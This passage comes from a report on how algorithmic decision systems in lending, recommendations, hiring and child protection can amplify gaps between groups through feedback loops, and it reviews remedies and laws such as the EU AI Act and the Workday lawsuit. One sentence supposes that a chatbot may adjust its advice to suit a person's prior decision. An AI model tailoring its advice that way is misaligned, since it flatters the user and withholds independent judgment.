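Hu and colleagues used the 33 months of decisions to estimate two biases. Staff had a lasting preference for women, and they believed men were worse risks than women with similar backgrounds. The researchers then simulated how staff would have judged applicants from the experimental month with and without these biases. They also trained a standard machine-learning model on the repayment records of people the staff had approved, and tested it on some of the same month's applicants. The table shows how much more often women got a loan than men, among applicants who would repay.

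| | New applicants | Repeat applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Model trained on the staff's loans | 6.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Staff with both biases removed | 2.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Model trained after removing both biases | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |

The model roughly halved the gap for both new and repeat applicants. Across all applicants, the gap fell by less, from 9.7 points to 7.5, and oddly remained larger than the model's gap for either new or repeat applicants alone. This could happen if the mix of new and repeat applicants differed between men and women, but the paper doesn't explain it.

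Removing the staff's biases from the training data made a clear difference only for new applicants, where the model's gap fell from 6.9 points to 4.0. So more than half of that gap did not come from the biases that Hu and colleagues identified. The fall also conflicts with the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. If the model had reversed the staff's preference for women, removing that preference from the data should have widened the gap in women's favour.

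Hu and colleagues suggest training staff to be unbiased and having them judge new applicants, while a model judges repeat applicants. The figures support this plan only if training removes staff bias completely, because the 2.0-point gap comes from a simulation in which both staff biases were set to zero.

The study contains only one round of machine learning. A second model would learn from borrowers the first had approved, and these results don't show whether the gap would keep shrinking. The researchers also note that they didn't account for applicants changing their behaviour in response to earlier decisions.

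The company's records do cover repeated rounds of human decisions. Over the 33 months, the gap in approval rates between men and women did not shrink, but it was smaller among people who applied repeatedly. Staff could see how these borrowers had handled earlier loans, and Hu and colleagues conclude that this corrected some of the staff's mistaken beliefs. Part of the difference may instead arise because the company banned anyone who defaulted, which changed who could reapply. Still, feedback seems to have narrowed a gap at a real lender by giving staff new evidence about borrowers, though this could not help men the company had never approved.

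### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the songs, films or products to show a user, should be the easiest place to observe a feedback loop. Companies retrain them often on users' clicks, and users can click only on what the system shows them. Companies can also run live experiments on them cheaply.

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey of 127 studies of popularity bias, the tendency of recommender systems to favour items that are already popular. Of these studies, 115 tested their methods on a fixed set of past data without ever updating the model. Such a test can find a bias in the first model, but it can't find a feedback loop, because the model's recommendations never change the data. The paper also cites simulations in which a correction worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining.

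A literature review found only 24 studies, out of 347 records, that had tried to reduce bias and had tested the result over repeated rounds. Of these, 22 concerned recommender systems. The review classified 14 of the 24 as using only simulations and ten as including a test on live users. Only three of those ten measured fairness, and the other seven measured performance, such as how often people clicked.

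Fairness in this field often means fairness to items. One of the three live studies dealt with popular items crowding out others, and another with new products that had no sales history. These tests can show that a loop affects what people see, but they are poor evidence about gaps between groups of people. The review covers attempts to fix loops, so it can't show how often loops cause harm.

### Hiring and welfare fraud

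In an observational study of hiring, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by algorithms from one supplier. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm's recommendations had an adverse impact on their group under American employment standards. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce.

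The data cover 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022, according to eWeek's *Stanford Study*. Employers could have retrained their models in those four years, but the reported disparities are for the whole period. They don't show whether the gap grew from one version of a model to the next, so they aren't direct evidence of a feedback loop.

Bommasani and colleagues could work out how people would have fared at positions they never applied to, because the supplier's algorithms always produce the same result for the same applicant. The same method could test for a feedback loop. Running successive versions of one employer's model on a fixed set of applicants would show whether retraining had widened the gap, without interference from changes in who applied. Researchers would then need to check whether the earlier version's recommendations had caused the change, for instance by retraining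 the model without the decisions that version had influenced.

Welfare-fraud detection could have a loop much like the one in policing, because an agency can confirm fraud only among the people it investigates. An agency could measure any such loop by also investigating a random sample of claims each year and comparing the fraud found there with what each new model predicts for each group.

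## What changes to a pipeline reduce amplification, and what does the law require?

An agency could measure a feedback loop by investigating a random sample of welfare claims. This would also weaken the loop, because the agency could train its next model on cases that the current one didn't select. Other remedies address other causes of amplification, but researchers have tested few of them on real decisions.

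| Change | Cause it addresses | Best test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Show a prediction without a recommendation | Fear of blame for going against advice | Randomised field trial, but no comparison with a recommendation |
| Show a recommendation without a score | People giving predicted risk more weight | No direct field test |
| Decide before seeing the advice | Copying the model | Laboratory experiments |
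| Require reasons for overrides and track them by group | Unequal overrides | Field studies of wider reforms |
| Decide in teams | One person's bias or missing knowledge | Field trial, but team size wasn't random |
| Accept some cases at random | Outcomes missing for rejected people | One month at one lender |
| Keep a share of fresh human labels | Models learning from their own output | Simulations |
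| Introduce the system in stages | None directly, but it shows whether the gap has grown | Field trials |

### Changing the advice

In the Colorado child protection trial, teams saw a score from 1 to 20 but no recommendation. They faced no penalty for ignoring the score, yet they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. An agency therefore doesn't need to tell people what to do to get them to use a prediction. The trial had no group that received a recommendation, so it can't show whether leaving one out narrowed any gap. In Kentucky, the racial gap grew after the state added recommendations to risk levels that judges could already hear, which suggests that leaving recommendations out could reduce amplification.

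Grimon and Mills also examined whether the Colorado county should have made investigations compulsory at the highest scores. They looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate. Without the tool, such children's later hospital visits put them almost 0.6 standard deviations above average on the index of harm, compared with about 0.1 with the tool. The teams seem to have already found most of the children in danger, so a compulsory rule would have added many investigations for little benefit.

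The county's model used family history but not the current allegation. Staff knew this, and they heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Almost all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that people work better with a model when they have information it lacks and know what that information is. The trial didn't vary these conditions, so their suggestion is only a plausible explanation for one success.

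Showing a recommendation without a score might keep people from giving risk too much weight, which Green and Chen's participants did. But it could also make the recommendation more influential, since in the experiment on emergency calls, biased instructions skewed people's decisions but biased descriptions didn't.

### Changing how people decide

Asking people to decide before they see a model's advice should reduce copying, but it doesn't stop them from learning the model's bias. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before seeing the model's answer, and their first answers still moved towards its bias. With a chatbot, deciding first could even backfire, because the chatbot may adjust its advice to suit the decision.

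A better reason to record first decisions is that they help with measurement. If the invented company's recruiters recorded a choice before seeing each score, the company would have a human-alone decision, a model recommendation and a final decision for every applicant. It could then compare the gaps in all three without withholding the tool from anyone. The first decisions would be an imperfect baseline, since recruiters might make them carelessly or might already have picked up the model's bias.

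A company also has to count overrides in each direction, or it will miss the pattern that widens the gap. In the invented company, recruiters overrode the model 50 times in each group, so the override rate was 5% for both. But the overrides added 30 invitations in group A and removed 30 in group B.

Requiring people to give a reason for overriding the model may do little if a couple of words will suffice, as in Kentucky. Allegheny County had a stricter rule, that a supervisor must approve exceptions, but neither place tested its requirement separately from the rest of its reform. A strict rule also discourages people from correcting the model's mistakes. A company could avoid favouring the model by asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the model's advice.

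Another option is to have teams make decisions. Colorado's teams had to agree unanimously on each case. Some gaps narrowed more in the larger teams, though the county didn't set team sizes at random. Grimon and Mills cite research by Chiang and colleagues in which groups using AI support made fairer decisions than individuals did. However, a team whose members share a bias has less chance of correcting it.

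### Changing the data

Random acceptance gives a lender repayment data on applicants it would otherwise reject. In the earlier example, a bank wrongly estimated group B's repayment rate at 75%, based on 20 loans, and stopped lending to the group. Suppose 200 people from group B apply every year and the bank lends to a random 5% of them, or 10 people. If their true repayment rate is 85%, the bank's estimate will on average rise back to its 80% standard after 20 new loans, which takes two years. If the true rate is 75%, those 20 loans will on average produce five defaults, only one more than the standard allows.

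The Asian lender that approved every applicant for a month showed that a real company can do this, but Hu and colleagues didn't track the effect over several rounds of retraining. Random acceptance is harder to justify when the decision is whether to release a defendant whom a judge considers dangerous. Courts can sometimes learn from differences between judges instead.

Fresh human labels limit how far a model can drift when it learns from its own output. In the earlier example using Taori and Hashimoto's formula, raising the human share of new labels from 10% to 25% would lower the limit from 10 points to 4. Labelers must work without seeing the model's answers, and preferably without having used the model recently. Even then, their labels will still carry any bias they started with. Reweighting existing records costs less than collecting new labels, but it can't help where the system has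 no records.

Of the 24 studies on feedback loops that Stoecker and colleagues reviewed, 17 changed how a model learns, and only two changed its data before training. More than half of the studies measured only performance, so they can't show whether a remedy made outcomes fairer.

An organisation that introduces a system in stages can detect a widening gap before the system reaches everyone. The groups are easier to compare if people who return stay in the same one. Colorado's trial kept each household in one group, but a trial of a similar tool elsewhere assigned whole teams by the day, so families reported more than once could move between groups, which made the groups harder to compare. The pandemic also disrupted that trial, and it was too small to detect effects on later outcomes.

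### Can a model use group membership?

Some of the remedies that are most direct in theory require the model to use each person's group membership. A prediction that uses this information can correct a manager's exaggerated belief about two groups, and Ge and colleagues' safe advice also depends on it. In American hiring, both could be illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lending law also restricts the use of such characteristics.

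Employment law can hold an employer liable for a neutral practice that has an unjustified "disparate impact" on a group. Employers therefore need data on group membership to find gaps between groups, but they can't simply use that data to adjust people's scores.

The manager example shows why the conflict is hard to resolve. The group-aware model narrowed the gap in the manager's estimates, but it lowered the prediction for every member of group B by 2 points solely because of group membership. An applicant could reasonably object to that, even though the manager would have imposed a larger penalty without the model. A judge might reply that the manager should not be using group averages at all. That is the correct legal standard for hiring, but it won't remove a belief that the manager doesn't admit to.

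The rule differs by field. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a sentencing score to use gender because doing so made the score more accurate.

Employers can often narrow a gap between groups without scoring anyone by group. They can use group data to compare models that predict equally well and choose the fairest. They can also change what the model predicts, as researchers did with the hospital algorithm. The law is less settled on how far an engineer may use group data to train a model that doesn't use group when it scores applicants. The EU AI Act lets providers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions, but this alone doesn't make it lawful to score applicants by group.

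### What regulators examine

Few rules require anyone to measure the gap that automation adds to final decisions.

| Rule | Applies from | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit | Whether the system's design supports human oversight |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit | Whether the system's outputs could bias its later inputs |
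| New York City, Local Law 144 | 2023 | The tool's selection rates or scores |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation and review of individual decisions |
| California, privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Systems that decide without real human involvement |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Discriminatory effects of an employer's use of AI |
| Federal employment law | Already in force | One stage of selection, or sometimes the whole process |

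#### The European Union

The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the delay left the duties on human oversight and data governance unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly provided more time.

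Article 14 requires a provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much and can disregard or reverse its output. Experiments give little reason to think that awareness is enough. Most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed their adviser's mistakes and still copied many of them.

Article 15 covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This rule clearly covers a model that updates itself every week. It less clearly covers a model that stays fixed until an engineer replaces it once a year, as in the invented company's loop. Article 10, on training data, may cover that case because it requires providers to look for bias, especially where outputs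 influence future inputs.

Both articles focus on the system and its design. A provider could meet them without comparing decisions made using the system with those people would have made without it. Much will depend on technical standards, because a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

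#### New York City

New York City requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest rate of any group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The city sets no pass mark, but breaking the law can cost an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

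This tests the tool. In the invented company, the model recommended 380 people from group A and 340 from group B, a ratio of 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. After the recruiters' overrides, the company invited 410 people from group A and 310 from group B, a ratio of 0.76, which fails the rule.

Comparing scores with the median can also hide the effect of a strict cut-off. In the earlier example of two bell-shaped distributions, about 54% of group A and 46% of group B would score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If an employer interviewed only people above the high cut-off in that example, the ratio would be 0.67. The audit's figure would be accurate for scores but would understate the disparity in interviews.

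#### Colorado and California

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The old version required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, while the new one mainly requires notice and disclosure, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift towards real-world outcomes. That description fits the outcomes of individual decisions, but a company could carry out the main duties without comparing outcomes across groups.

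Under the new law, a company must explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and the person affected can ask for "meaningful human review". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the reviewer must have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. These requirements address over-reliance more concretely than a duty to be aware of it. Companies must also keep records for at least three years, which could help an investigator calculate a gap later.

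Reviewing decisions only on request could widen the gap between groups, though. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of group A and 50% of group B. One in five refused applicants from group A asks for a review, but only one in ten from group B does, and half of the reviews in each group succeed. The refusal rates fall to 36% and 47.5%, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 11.5 even though every review was fair.

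Individuals cannot sue under the act. 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that in discrimination cases under other state laws, developers and the companies using their systems share liability according to fault. Enforcement of the act may start slowly. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described it as suspended after the AI company xAI challenged the earlier law.

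California's new privacy regulations cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a system falls outside the rules if a human reviewer understands its output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. This could exclude much of hiring. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Their own experiment suggests that such review can leave a model's bias almost intact.

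### Lawsuits over hiring

Anti-discrimination law comes closer to covering the whole pipeline. Illinois bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, under a law that AI Law Tracker lists as in effect since January 2026. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Federal discrimination law can apply to a single stage of a pipeline as well as to the final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this final result didn't protect the state from a claim that the test was discriminatory. Applicants can also challenge a whole process as one practice if they show that its parts can't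 be separated for analysis. A presidential order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so private lawsuits now matter more.

The most important of these cases is *Mobley v. Workday*, which applicants filed in 2023 against a company whose software many employers use to screen candidates. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants to proceed with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says its technology considers only qualifications, not protected traits, and the court hasn't decided whether the software discriminated.

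Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest arguments that it made none of the disputed decisions, and that employers choose which features to turn on and whom to reject. Workday wants to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, and the court will hear its request on 9 March 2027. If courts accept the argument in full, there could be no one to hold responsible for the overall pattern, because Workday would not count as a decision-maker and each of the hundreds of employers saw only a small part of it.

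Workday also notes that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence because most people who join such a lawsuit were rejected, so their reports would look alike even if the features had doubled the gap between older and younger applicants. A useful comparison would cover all applicants, by age, before and after each employer turned a feature on. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include age, so that comparison isn't yet possible.

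### Is testing the whole system too slow and expensive?

Dane County's trial began in 2017 and its final report came out in 2024, but the trial was still too small to settle the question of race. An employer might replace its model several times in that period. Businesses already object to the cost of lighter duties. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado published no estimate of what its rules would cost. The Chamber wants businesses to have at least a year to comply after the final rules appear.

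The Colorado child protection agency's trial took 17 months, barely changed the staff's routine and relied on existing records. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, plus $15,000 a year to maintain after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the public at least $1.25 million by preventing serious harm to about 20 children. A quarter of that saving would cover the initial cost. These figures leave out the cost of the research, and the number of children is uncertain.

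Trials should be easier in hiring, where a company learns within weeks whom its recruiters invited. Detecting a 4-point change in Dane County's racial gap would take roughly 15,000 cases. The hiring supplier that Bommasani and colleagues studied would receive that many in less than a week, although reliable results for small groups or individual employers would take longer.
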